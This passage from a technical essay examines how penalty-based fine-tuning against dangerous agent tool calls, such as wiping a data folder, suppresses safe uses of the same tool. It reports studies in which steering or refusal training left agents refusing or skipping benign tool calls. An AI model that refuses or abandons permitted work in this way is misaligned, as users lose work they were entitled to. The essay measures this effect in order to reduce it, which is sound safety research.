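| `dist` | +0.02 | 0.0199 | 0.0077 |
| `data` | −1.00 | 0.0001 | 0.000014 |

The harmless `dist` loses about 140 times as much probability as `data`, because its logit rises so much less than that of `build`.

Ren and Sutherland (2024) call this the *squeezing effect* in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They prove, for a simple classifier, that penalising one option lowers its probability and raises that of the most likely other option. The remaining options tend to become less likely when the model is confident and the penalised option is unlikely. Both conditions hold for a rare dangerous argument. In one simulation with 50 options, they penalised an option with a probability of about 0.00001. The probability of the most likely option rose sharply, and all the others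 fell, including three that had been fairly likely.

Ren and Sutherland also looked for the squeezing effect in language models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Over eight passes of DPO, the log-probability of the tokens the model ranked highest at each position in the preferred response rose from −113 to −63, while the preferred response, the rejected one and the other responses they tracked all became less likely. But the simple proof covers only the half of DPO that pushes the rejected response down. They note that raising the preferred response's probability cancels some of the effect when the two contexts are identical, as they are in a pair of tool calls up to the first difference. The effect is therefore a more direct concern when the penalised call isn't paired with a safe one.

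In the build-folder example, squeezing helps because the probability goes to the folder the user asked for. It would do harm if the most likely alternative were `uploads`, which holds the customers' only copies of their documents. The penalty identifies the wrong folder but gives no information about which one is right.

Sometimes the model's next choice is good enough. Zhu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model by penalising its wrong answers without rewarding correct ones. Its accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 63.2% to 75.7%, close to the 76.6% from PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that used both rewards and penalties. But these were the model's own mistakes, in a subject where it already had a good chance of being right. A trainer may instead write a dangerous call that the model would almost never make.

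To counter squeezing, Ren and Sutherland fine-tune the model on both the preferred and the rejected responses before starting DPO, which makes the rejected ones less unlikely. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers in 69% of comparisons and Claude did in 60%. This is reasonable for chat, where the rejected answer is often only slightly worse, but for a catastrophic deletion it would mean first training the agent to wipe the data folder.

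### Small pushes on the tool's name

With the log penalty, each push on a shared token is only 0.01, but the pushes add up because the same tool name appears in every dangerous example for that tool, while the wrong arguments vary. If 5,000 deletion examples each name a different folder, each folder name gets one push close to 1. The token `delete` gets 5,000 pushes of 0.01, or 50 in total, and the pushes get stronger as `delete` becomes less likely.

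A simple calculation shows how this can go unnoticed. Suppose every example acts on the same logits at the start of the call, one alternative to `delete` holds the remaining probability, the learning rate is 0.01, and nothing else in training supports `delete`. The log penalty then takes about 4,620 examples to lower the probability of `delete` from 0.99 to 0.90, but only about 510 more to lower it to 0.50. A trainer who checked after the first 1,000 examples would find it at about 0.988 and might conclude that the penalty was harmless. Unlikelihood would lower it from 0.99 to 0.50 in about 280 examples.

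Most training runs also include safe calls, which counteract the penalty on the tool name. An *anchor term* is a loss that raises or preserves the probability of text worth keeping, and the simplest kind is ordinary fine-tuning on the safe call. It pushes `delete` up with strength $1-p$, the same strength as the log penalty's downward push. If each dangerous call is matched by one safe call in the same context and with the same weight, the two pushes on the tool name cancel exactly.

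Unlikelihood is much harder to anchor. With $k$ safe calls for every dangerous one, the two pushes balance when

$$k(1-p) = p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{k}{k+1}.$$

With one safe call per dangerous call, the probability of `delete` settles at 0.5. Keeping it at 0.99 requires 99 safe calls for each dangerous one, or weighting the safe calls more heavily to the same effect. A mask removes the direct penalty on the tool name, so the safe and dangerous calls no longer need to be balanced this way.

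### From logits to parameters

These calculations treat logits as if training could adjust them one at a time. In fact, training changes the model's parameters, and the same parameters produce the logits at every position and in every context. Ren and Sutherland describe the effect of one small training step by the approximate formula

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\, A(x_o)\, K(x_o, x_u)\, G(x_u).$$

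Here $x_u$ is the context used for the update, $x_o$ is another context, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. $G$ contains the pushes on the logits calculated above. $K$, the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how strongly a change made for one context carries over to the other. $A$ converts the changes in logits into changes in log-probability. For example, training a small network that classifies handwritten digits on a picture of a 4 also makes it more likely to classify a 9 as a 4, because the pictures look alike.

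The worked numbers give only $G$. For the tool name, $K$ is probably large, because requests to delete something look much alike and the model is at the same stage of writing the call. A penalty on `delete` in a dangerous example could therefore carry over to many safe deletions. The penalty on the decisive token, `data`, may also carry over. It applies when the user wanted the build folder cleared, but some of it could affect cases where the user does want to wipe the data folder.

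Similar calls can also interfere with each other through the model's internal representations. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) traces *likelihood displacement*, a fall in the probability of the preferred response during preference training, to pairs whose responses have similar internal representations, a similarity that logits alone do not reveal. *GAW-PO* notes a related limit in its own method, which rescales each preferred token so that the total movement of the logits is 1 but does not equalise the effect on the parameters.

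The effect of a penalty also depends on the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter changes. Zhang and colleagues used AdamW, which they point out is scale-invariant, meaning that multiplying the whole loss by a constant makes little difference to the updates. If a tiny unlikelihood push on a rare token were the only thing in the loss, it could therefore have a larger effect than you would expect from the table. But with 20 shared tokens in the same loss, their pushes would still far outweigh it.

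The clearest evidence that tokens excluded by a mask can still change comes from reinforcement learning on logic puzzles. In *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) proved, under assumptions about the network's layers, that the size of a single token's gradient lies between two multiples of $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. This agrees with the log penalty's emphasis on unlikely tokens. The researchers then updated a 7-billion-parameter model using only tokens with probabilities below 0.25. The high-probability tokens, which had no direct update, changed more than they did when the researchers updated only tokens above 0.75.

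Their updates included rewards as well as penalties, so the experiment does not show how far a masked penalty would lower the probability of a tool's name. It does show that a token's probability can change even when the token is given zero weight. In the worked call, a mask removes the direct push of 0.2 on the shared tokens, but the push of 0.98 on the decisive token can still change their probabilities through the model's parameters.

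## Losing safe uses of the same tool, and measuring the loss

Changes to the shared tokens do the most harm when they carry over to other requests. A model penalised for dangerous deletions may become less likely to clear build folders or remove old logs, even though the trainer never penalised those calls. *Collateral suppression* is this unwanted fall in the probability of safe uses of the same tool.

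To put a number on it, take $N$ requests for which the right response is a call to that tool. As before, $G(x)$ is the set of calls that are safe in context $x$ and do what the user asked. A working measure is the average fall in the total probability of those calls:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\pi_{\text{before}}(G(x_i)\mid x_i) - \pi_{\text{after}}(G(x_i)\mid x_i)\right].$$

If the agent handled 94% of such requests correctly before training and 80% afterwards, $S$ is about 0.14. The requests have to make the target clear, because when it is unclear the agent should often ask before deleting anything, and a fall in immediate deletions may then be an improvement.

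### Problems that look similar

Over-refusal means declining harmless requests. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha et al., 2026) measures it as the share of benign prompts that a model declines in words. An agent can stop deleting files without ever refusing. For example, it might list the contents of the build folder, report their total size, and end its turn.

In likelihood displacement, the preferred response in a training pair loses probability. *Unintentional Unalignment* calls this benign when the probability goes to responses that are just as good. For example, if the agent starts writing `/srv/app/build/` with a trailing slash instead of `/srv/app/build`, the preferred call loses probability but the folder still gets cleared. $S$ doesn't change, because $G(x)$ contains both versions.

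If an agent gets worse by about the same amount at deleting files, sending email and searching a calendar, the training has probably damaged the model as a whole. A test of collateral suppression therefore needs some requests for unrelated tools as a control.

### How a penalty spreads

A simplified calculation shows why similar requests suffer most. *Unintentional Unalignment* describes a language model as a network that turns the text so far into a vector $h$, followed by a matrix with one vector $w_v$ for each token $v$. The token's logit is the product $w_v \cdot h$. Suppose one training step applies the log penalty to token $y$ in a context with vector $h_u$, and changes only the token vectors. It subtracts $\eta(1-p)h_u$ from $w_y$, so in another context, with vector $h_o$, the token's logit changes by

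$$\Delta z_y = -\eta\,(1-p)\,(h_u \cdot h_o).$$

Suppose all the vectors have length 1. Just before the tool name, a routine deletion might have a similarity $h_u \cdot h_o$ of 0.9 to a dangerous one, while a request to summarise a document might have a similarity of only 0.1. The routine deletion then gets 90% of the push against `delete` that the dangerous one gets, and the summary request gets 10%.

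With a mask, the same calculation applies to `data` instead of `delete`, so the requests most at risk are those where the user actually wants to wipe the data folder.

The total effect is hard to calculate in advance, so trainers have to measure it. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) warns against using the effect of a single negative update to explain a whole training run, because the model keeps changing and the negative loss interacts with the positive one. *Gradient Coupling* (2025), on reinforcement learning for agents, adds that a negative update may even encourage the mistake it penalises.

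### Steering towards refusal

Experiments on refusals show that a safety intervention can affect tool calls unevenly. Gupta and colleagues wrote 2,304 prompts in finance, healthcare, education and law, and gave them to five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each harmful request appeared once as plain chat and twice with tools attached. They checked the tool name and arguments of every call against 20 fixed rules. One rule catches a request for a patient's record with `include_phi=True`, a single argument that makes the call unsafe by adding protected health information.

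Models often made unsafe calls for requests they had refused in chat. Qwen3-14B refused 75% of the harmful requests in chat, but made an unsafe call on 52% of those same requests when it had tools. Across the five models, this unsafe-call rate ranged from 10% to 52%.

The researchers then tried to strengthen refusal by *steering*, which changes a model's internal activations while it runs. They took the average activations on harmful prompts, subtracted the average on benign prompts, and added the difference to the model's activations at varying strengths. The table shows their results before and after steering, excluding settings that made at least a quarter of the output unusable.

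| Model and steering | Unsafe calls on harmful requests | Any tool call on benign requests | Over-refusal on benign requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, light | 27% → 17% | 51% → 52% | 3% → 3% |
| Mistral-7B, strong | 27% → 1% | 51% → 5% | 3% → 8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, strong | 52% → 2% | 93% → 12% | 3% → 41% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12% → 4% | 39% → 7% | 22% → 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% → 24% | 66% → 48% | 0% → 8% |

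Strong steering nearly eliminated unsafe calls in Mistral and Llama, but it also removed about 90% of calls on benign requests. Light steering of Mistral cut unsafe calls by more than a third with no visible loss of calls on benign requests.

The last two columns show why over-refusal is a poor substitute for measuring tool use. Under strong steering, Mistral's tool calls on benign requests fell by 46 percentage points, while its over-refusal rose by only 5. In Gemma, calls on benign requests fell by 32 points and over-refusal also fell, so a developer who tracked only refusals would have thought the model had become more helpful.

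Steering also did little to make the remaining calls safer. At the strong setting, Llama called a tool on 3% of harmful requests, but 80% of those calls were unsafe, up from 67% before steering. A lower rate of dangerous calls can mean only that the agent is acting less, so a trainer should also measure what share of its remaining calls are dangerous.

### Small fine-tunes on text refusals

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, used a small fine-tune, which changes the model's parameters, unlike steering. They trained seven models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, on 80 harmful requests paired with short written refusals and 80 benign instructions paired with ordinary answers. The training data contained no tool calls. They then gave each model a tool that fetches a web page, and 296 new harmful requests that each named a page to use. Each request also had a benign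 version that asked for a summary of the same page.

| Model | Tool calls on harmful requests | Tool calls on benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% → 50.7% | 100% → 99.0% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5% → 29.7% | 99.7% → 94.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% → 28.4% | 100% → 95.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2% → 28.0% | 100% → 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% → 99.0% | 99.3% → 100% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
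| Mistral-7B | 7.8% → 0% | 95.3% → 0% |

Learning to refuse in text led Llama-3.1-8B, Hermes and Mistral-Nemo to make fewer harmful calls and only slightly fewer benign ones. Granite and Mistral-7B stopped using the tool. If the researchers had measured only harmful calls, these two would have ranked best, because they made none. Qwen repeated tool-call tokens and called the tool on almost everything.

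Nawal and colleagues treat the results for Qwen, Granite and Mistral-7B as failures of the training recipe and leave them out of their comparison. This is reasonable because they were asking whether refusal training carries over to tool calls. But the failures are some of the most useful results for studying collateral suppression, because a developer could easily make the same mistake. The refusals may not have caused the failures, though, since all 160 training examples ended in text and the models may have learned to answer in text whatever the request. The researchers also used only one random seed per model, and their tool can only read pages, so a tool that deletes files might give different results.

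### Preference training on agents

DPO uses a negative signal more directly. In *ToolRLA*, Liu (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to help financial advisers look up clients' portfolios and market data. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, Liu used DPO on 2,038 pairs of responses that compliance officers had ranked. The first version over-refused 8% of the time. After Liu added about 300 pairs in which a helpful answer was ranked above an overcautious one, and raised $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2, over-refusal fell to 1.5%.

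Liu made both changes together, so it is impossible to tell how much each one helped. The extra pairs reinforce helpful behaviour. The higher $\beta$ makes DPO's updates shrink sooner. The factor that scales them halves after a 243-fold change in the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, instead of a 59,049-fold change.

The DPO pairs were about wording, such as whether a response speculated that a client was "losing confidence in the market", rather than tool arguments. The DPO stage does not seem to have harmed tool use overall, since the task completion rate rose from 88% to 91% and the tool error rate fell from 15% to 14%. Those figures cover all tasks, so losses in a rarely used tool might not show up in them.

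*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) studies a setting closer to accidental deletion. It uses the ToolEmu benchmark, which has 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, the user's disk is nearly full and the agent has to free as much space as possible. Other language models score each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness. An agent that refuses everything typically gets 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness.

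Plaut collected 3,888 attempts from a range of models and paired up attempts at the same task whose scores differed by at least 2 points. He used DPO to train four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters for safety, for helpfulness, for one and then the other, or for the average of the two scores. He trained on half the tasks and tested on the other half. Across all these runs, the changes in safety and helpfulness lay close to a downward-sloping line, which accounted for 77% of the variation. For example, safety training with $\beta = 0.05$ raised Phi 4's safety score from 1.78 to 2.81 and lowered its helpfulness score from 2.67 to 1.53.

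Training on both scores together gave another point on the same line. The benchmark doesn't force this result, since an agent that gathers information to find a safe approach and then acts usually gets 3 on both scales. The training data also included attempts by models that scored well on both. A shortage of data may be part of the explanation, because the combined datasets had only 2,093 and 3,580 pairs, compared with more than 10,000 for each single goal.

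The line also averages scores from two evaluators that sometimes disagreed. When Plaut trained Phi 4 on helpfulness and then on safety with $\beta = 0.1$, the scores from GPT-5 mini rose on both measures, from 2.20 to 2.30 for helpfulness and from 1.30 to 2.02 for safety. With the same training procedure, the helpfulness score from Qwen 3 32B fell from 2.67 to 1.81. The two evaluators judged separately trained models, because Plaut used one evaluator's scores for training and the other's for testing. Even so, a disagreement this large makes the size of the trade-off uncertain.

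Plaut also found that when he trained models on safety first and helpfulness second, about 84% of the safety gain remained and helpfulness recovered only modestly. A trainer who has suppressed a tool by accident shouldn't assume that later helpfulness training will restore its use.

None of these studies isolates the effect of choosing which tokens to penalise. Gupta and colleagues add a vector to the activations, Nawal and colleagues fine-tune on written answers, and Liu applies DPO to complete responses. Plaut masks the simulated tools' output but applies the training loss to every token the agent wrote. The studies show that safety interventions can suppress tool use, but they do not show how much of that suppression a mask limiting the penalty to dangerous arguments would prevent.

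### What to measure

A fair comparison of whole-sequence and masked penalties should measure both dangerous calls and lost safe uses of the same tool. The *dangerous-call rate* is the share of test requests on which the agent makes a dangerous call. The *same-tool safe-call rate* is the share of requests needing that tool on which it makes a correct, safe call. The difference in this rate before and after training estimates $S$. The tests should use folders, recipients and wording that didn't appear in training, and include the control requests for other tools.

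Ordinary safe calls may be too easy a test of whether a model has kept the safe uses of a tool. A model could still clear build folders but lose the ability to delete anything with an alarming name. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides useful test material. The researchers built a program that checks shell commands before they run, and tested it partly on 547 harmless commands from NL2Bash, a public collection of commands with English descriptions. Of these, 377 look ordinary and 170 look dangerous, such as one that finds temporary files and passes them to `rm`. The researchers removed commands that would be dangerous in any context.

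CARE's results suggest that such traps matter. CARE wrongly blocked 0.9% of the safe commands in its main test, but 8% to 13% of those in samples from the pool of 547. The pools differ in other ways too, so the traps may not explain the whole gap.

To test a trained model instead, a researcher could give it the English descriptions and run the commands it writes in a sandbox. Comparing the text of each command with the original would undercount correct answers, because many different commands can do the same job. Each test would need a set of files, because the descriptions don't specify what is in a folder.

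Finally, a trainer can compute how the log-probability of each half of a pair has changed:

$$\Delta^{+} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y^+\mid x)}, \qquad \Delta^{-} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y^-\mid x)}.$$

This needs no sampling, so it works even when the dangerous call has a probability of one in a million. A trainer should report both numbers, not just the difference that DPO uses.

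### A worked example

The table compares two invented models, one trained with a whole-sequence penalty and one with a masked penalty. The last two rows use the build-folder pair, with the starting probabilities from the first section.

| Measure | Before training | Whole-sequence penalty | Masked penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic deletions in 3,000 trials | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct safe deletions, out of 500 | 470 | 400 | 465 |
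| Correct commands that look dangerous, out of 170 | 150 | 110 | 132 |
| Correct calls to other tools, out of 500 | 460 | 455 | 458 |
| $\Delta^+$ for the build folder | – | −0.17 | −0.01 |
| $\Delta^-$ for the data folder | – | −4.79 | −4.63 |

The whole-sequence penalty reduced safe deletions by 14 percentage points but calls to other tools by only 1 point, so nearly all of the loss is specific to deletion. The masked penalty reduced safe deletions by 1 point, which could be chance. Suppose the model got eight requests wrong that it had previously got right, and three right that it had previously got wrong. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 23% of the time. The same reasoning applies to Liu and colleagues' finding that adding a language model to their checker corrected three commands and made none wrong. The probability of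 a split that uneven is $2 \times (1/2)^3$, or 25%.

On commands that look dangerous, the masked penalty cost about 11 points. A trainer who tested only routine deletions would have missed this loss.

The log-probabilities come from assuming that both penalties raise the probability of `build` from 0.98 to 0.99 and divide that of `data` by 100. The whole-sequence penalty also lowers the combined probability of the other thirteen tokens from 0.90 to 0.75, while the masked one lowers it to 0.88. In both models, $\Delta^+ - \Delta^-$ is 4.62 and the DPO loss with $\beta = 0.1$ is 0.49. These values match because a change in the shared tokens affects both calls equally and cancels out. Judged on $\Delta^-$ alone, the whole-sequence penalty looks slightly better, but only because it makes the model less likely to delete anything.

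The first row shows very little. If the true rate of catastrophes is $r$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-r)^n$. The largest rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time is

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If no catastrophe occurs in 3,000 trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability is 0.1%, or one in 1,000 requests. The untrained model deletes the data folder with probability 0.00009, well below that bound, and would also complete 3,000 trials without a catastrophe about 76% of the time. Bringing the bound below the untrained rate would take about 33,000 trials without a catastrophe, and showing a tenfold improvement would take about 330,000.

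The trials also have to be independent. Ten samples from each of 300 requests make 3,000 trials but cover only 300 situations. If none of the 300 requests led to a catastrophe, the upper bound on the share of similar requests that would lead to one within ten samples is 1%.

The automatic checking rules that Gupta and colleagues used fired on 1.4% to 3.4% of benign runs with tools. With that many alarms, someone testing for events as rare as one in 10,000 would have to read every flagged call.

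Log-probabilities help with rare calls because they directly show the hundredfold fall in the probability of `data`, but each one covers only a single exact call. If training moved some probability from `data` to `uploads`, which also holds irreplaceable files, $\Delta^-$ would improve while the danger remained. A trainer needs to score several dangerous alternatives for each request, and also to sample calls in case the model produces a dangerous one that nobody thought of.

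Small losses also matter more when dangers are rare. Liu and colleagues calculate that if 1% of commands were dangerous, their checker would stop about 76 dangerous commands in every 10,000 and wrongly block about 90 safe ones. The danger is much rarer in the invented example, where either penalty would prevent about 0.9 catastrophic deletions over 10,000 requests like the build-folder one. The whole-sequence penalty would also prevent 1,400 correct deletions, and the masked penalty about 100. Compared with no penalty, the whole-sequence penalty would be worth using only if losing the data folder were at least 1,600 times as bad as failing to clear a build folder. Losing customers' only records could easily be that bad, but the masked penalty would give almost the same protection while preventing a fourteenth as many correct deletions.

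## Penalties masked to the decisive tokens

The masked model in that comparison is hypothetical. Experiments with real models on related problems, mainly secure code generation and unlearning, suggest that a mask can make a penalty much more effective, but that a mask alone doesn't protect the rest of the model.

### The masked loss

For a dangerous call $y^-$ with $T$ tokens, the masked penalty is

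$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t\,\ell(p_t), \qquad p_t = \pi_\theta(y^-_t \mid x, y^-_{<t}),$$

where $m_t$ is 1 at a decisive token and 0 everywhere else. The function $\ell$ is any penalty on a single token, such as $\log p$ or the unlikelihood loss.

In the build-folder example, thirteen of the fourteen terms vanish, leaving only $\ell(\pi_\theta(\texttt{data} \mid c))$. The four tokens after `data` have no effect, so a trainer could cut the call off after `data`.

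A mask doesn't give the log penalty a floor. Negative preference optimization has a brake, and Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, adapt it to weighted tokens by replacing the sum of log-probabilities with a weighted sum. With the mask above, the ratio that controls the brake becomes

$$r = \frac{\pi_\theta(\texttt{data} \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\texttt{data} \mid c)}.$$

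The model can no longer reduce the loss by making `delete` less likely. The trainer can also choose $\beta$ to suit how far the probability of `data` should fall. With $\beta$ at about 0.24, the weight on the penalty halves once `data` has become 100 times less likely.

### Evidence from secure code generation

Insecure programs are the closest tested case, because a vulnerability often sits in a few tokens, such as `bits=1024`. Unlike catastrophic tool calls, however, these mistakes are common. Before any security training, the models in these studies wrote insecure programs at least a quarter of the time, and more than 95% of the time on one benchmark.

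*Large Language Models for Code* introduced the approach with SVEN, which freezes the model and trains a short sequence of vectors, about 0.1% of the model's size, to steer its output. The loss favours the secure version over the insecure one on code that a security fix changed, and an anchor term keeps the next-token probabilities on unchanged code close to the original model's. SVEN raised the share of secure programs written by a 2.7-billion-parameter model from 59.1% to 92.3%, with little change in the model's ability to write working code.

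SafeCoder, the method in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, uses two masked losses, one for each program in a pair:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{sec}} = -\sum_t m^+_t \log \pi_\theta(y^+_t \mid x, y^+_{<t}), \qquad \mathcal{L}^{\text{vul}} = -\sum_t m^-_t \log\!\big(1-\pi_\theta(y^-_t \mid x, y^-_{<t})\big).$$

The first loss raises the probability of the tokens that make one program secure, such as `2048`. The second is an unlikelihood loss, which lowers the probability of the tokens that make the other program insecure, such as `1024`. Neither affects the shared code directly. SafeCoder trains on these pairs mixed with 5 to 12 times as much ordinary instruction data.

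The researchers tested six models on 60 coding scenarios, with 100 programs for each. With ordinary instruction tuning, 59% to 70% of the programs were secure, and adding SafeCoder raised this to between 89% and 93%. On HumanEval, a benchmark of general programming problems, pass@1 (the share of problems a model solves on the first attempt) fell by 0.9 to 2.7 points.

They then removed parts of the method from two of the models:

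| Model | Training | Secure programs | HumanEval pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | Full method | 92.1% | 19.4% |
| StarCoder-1B | No masks | 79.9% | 20.1% |
| StarCoder-1B | No unlikelihood | 87.0% | 19.3% |
| Phi-2 | Full method | 90.9% | 46.1% |
| Phi-2 | No masks | 80.3% | 47.1% |
| Phi-2 | No unlikelihood | 79.0% | 46.7% |

The masks added 11 to 12 points of security, but both models scored slightly higher on HumanEval without them. This is surprising, because unlikelihood on a whole program strongly penalises its shared tokens. The ordinary instruction data probably offset much of that penalty.

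HumanEval may also miss a model's avoidance of the functions in the insecure examples. It tests general programming rather than those particular functions, much like the control requests for other tools. A model that had stopped calling `RSA.generate` altogether could still do well on it. The security score wouldn't reveal the problem either, because a program that avoids a risky function counts as secure.

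There are some signs that this happens. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* warns that a model may stop using functions such as `os.popen` even when the task needs them. Its researchers inspected errors and found models using wrappers in place of simpler functions from risky libraries, but they give no counts, so the size of this effect is unknown.

SafeCoder's security gains were also narrow. On vulnerability types absent from its training data, the share of secure programs changed by −4.0, +1.1, −0.5 and +9.7 percentage points in four models. If tool calls behave the same way, training on examples of wrong deletions will do little to prevent misdirected emails.

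### Localized preference optimization

*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* introduces *localized preference optimization* (LPO), which applies the mask inside a preference loss. LPO builds on SimPO, a method similar to DPO but without a reference model. SimPO divides each response's log-probability by its length and aims for a fixed margin between the resulting scores of the preferred and rejected responses.

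The training data consists of 9,987 pairs of Python programs written by GPT-4o, each with an explanation of the flaw and its fix. The models first learn to write the explanation and the secure program through ordinary fine-tuning. LPO then compares the two programs with `difflib`, sets $m^+$ and $m^-$ to 1 wherever they differ, and computes

$$\Delta = \frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\sum_t m^+_t \log \pi_\theta(y^+_t \mid x, y^+_{<t}) - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\sum_t m^-_t \log \pi_\theta(y^-_t \mid x, y^-_{<t}).$$

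The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LPO}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta-\gamma) - \alpha\sum_t (1-m^+_t)\log\pi_\theta(y^+_t \mid x, y^+_{<t}).$$

The first term trains the model to prefer the secure tokens by the margin $\gamma$. The second, the anchor term, applies ordinary fine-tuning to every token of the secure program outside the mask and to the explanation, which is the same for both programs. The researchers used $\beta = 10$, $\gamma = 5.4$ and $\alpha = 0.05$ for all models.

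For the build-folder pair, without an explanation, the mask picks out `build` and `data`, and the anchor covers the other thirteen tokens of the safe call. With the starting probabilities from the first section,

$$\Delta = \frac{10}{14}\left(\log 0.98 - \log 0.0001\right) \approx 6.6.$$

This already exceeds the margin, so the factor that scales the preference update, $\sigma(\gamma-\Delta)$, is only 0.24. It would be 0.93 if `data` had a probability of 0.02, and 0.01 if the probability were one in a million. DPO's factor starts at the same value in all three cases, because DPO measures change relative to a reference model. LPO with its published settings suits common mistakes, and a trainer would need a larger margin or a reference model to use it on rare ones.

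The researchers tested each component on StarCoder2, a model with 7 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of valid programs on Security Eval that have at least one security problem, and pass@1 on the Python part of HumanEvalX.

| Training | Insecure programs | HumanEvalX pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 33.2% |
| Fine-tuning only | 31.6% | 38.2% |
| Full LPO | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| LPO without localization | 32.0% | 38.3% |
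| LPO without the anchor | 8.0% | 27.4% |
| LPO without the explanation | 12.2% | 18.8% |
| LPO without fine-tuning first | 12.1% | 35.5% |

Without localization, the method is just SimPO. Removing localization removes the anchor as well as the mask, because the anchor covers only the tokens outside the mask. The result is almost the same as fine-tuning alone, so the whole-sequence loss barely changed the model. Here too, the mask made the penalty more effective, and there is no evidence that the whole-sequence version did more damage.

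The paper's explanation is that shared tokens dilute the signal from the important ones. This may be incomplete, because shared tokens before the first difference have the same context in both programs, so their opposing training updates largely cancel. Shared tokens after the first difference have different contexts and could still add noise.

The result without the anchor matters more for tool calls. Shared tokens had no weight in the preference loss, yet pass@1 fell by 11.5 points, to well below the untrained model's score. The researchers report that, without an anchor, models tend to write incoherent or unparseable code, which security analysers may then classify as safe. An agent could fail similarly by writing a malformed delete command, which would do no harm but would also leave the build folders in place.

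The anchor didn't fully protect the other models. Mistral-7B's pass@1 on HumanEvalX was 37.1% after fine-tuning, 36.7% after ordinary DPO and 28.7% after LPO. On MBXP, a second programming benchmark, all four models scored 0.3 to 3.5 points lower after LPO than after fine-tuning. A single anchor weight of 0.05 may have been too small for some of them.

### Masks based on labels

A mask can also come from labels, which helps when a dangerous example has no close safe counterpart. In *Mask-DPO*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to make fewer factual errors. A separate model labelled each sentence of a response as true or false. They then computed the loss only on the true sentences in the preferred response and the false sentences in the rejected one.

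| Model | Correct sentences | Incorrect sentences | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 461 | 476 | 49.2% |
| DPO without the mask | 446.6 | 206 | 68.4% |
| DPO with the mask | 547.6 | 161.4 | 77.5% |

These counts come closer to measuring collateral suppression than HumanEval does, because they show how much good content of the same kind the model still produces. The model produced slightly fewer correct sentences after ordinary DPO and many more after the masked version. However, the same model labelled the training data and graded the answers. With a different grader, the share correct rose only from 23.4% to 25.6% when Gu and colleagues added the mask.

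The gain in correct content also did not carry over to a different task. When the masked model wrote biographies, it made fewer errors partly because it stated fewer facts overall. Incorrect facts per biography fell from 31.6 to 15.2, and correct facts fell from 16.8 to 12.2.

### Selective unlearning

Unlearning experiments let us compare the benefit of a mask with that of an anchor. In *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*, Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) used pairs of assistant models trained on different parts of the data, for example one on all of it and the other only on the part to keep. Where the two models' predictions for a token differed enough, the researchers applied the log penalty to that token and the two on either side. They also fine-tuned on the data to keep.

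The table shows how well the models retained other knowledge on two benchmarks, MUSE (news articles) and TOFU (fictitious authors). The benchmarks use different scales, but higher scores are better on both.

| Training | MUSE | TOFU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Log penalty on every token | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| The same, with an anchor | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Selected tokens, with an anchor | 0.19–0.20 | 0.44–0.48 |

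All the trained models forgot almost everything they were supposed to. The anchor accounted for most of the recovery, and selecting tokens added a little more. On two other TOFU measures, which cover real authors and general facts, the anchored penalty scored higher when applied to every token than when applied only to selected tokens. Wan and colleagues did not test selected tokens without an anchor.

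Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, give a theoretical reason for selecting tokens. They assume that the gradients of important tokens point in directions that remove the unwanted knowledge, and that the gradients of all other tokens are at right angles to these. Dropping the other tokens then removes noise without losing any signal. But the assumption also implies that a penalty on the important tokens does little harm elsewhere, which is hard to reconcile with the result of running LPO without its anchor. Wu and Zhou also add an anchor, which keeps the model close to the original on retained data.

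These masks are all imperfect. Yüce and colleagues tested how well a perfect one would work on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, using true labels for the tokens that carried the facts to forget. They compared the log penalty with a saturated loss, $p^\beta \log p$, whose push fades as the token becomes less likely. The net score is the percentage of unwanted knowledge lost minus the percentage lost of the knowledge meant to be kept.

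| Penalised tokens | Loss | Unwanted knowledge lost | Retained knowledge lost | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | Log penalty | 47.4% | 7.9% | 39.5 |
| All tokens | Saturated | 50.0% | 8.5% | 41.5 |
| True labels | Saturated | 90.2% | 3.9% | 86.2 |

A perfect mask with the log penalty did slightly worse than the saturated loss with no mask. Combining the mask with the saturated loss did far better than either. These are single runs, but the gap of about 45 points is too large to dismiss. A trainer who sees no improvement from a mask with a poor loss shouldn't conclude that masks don't work.

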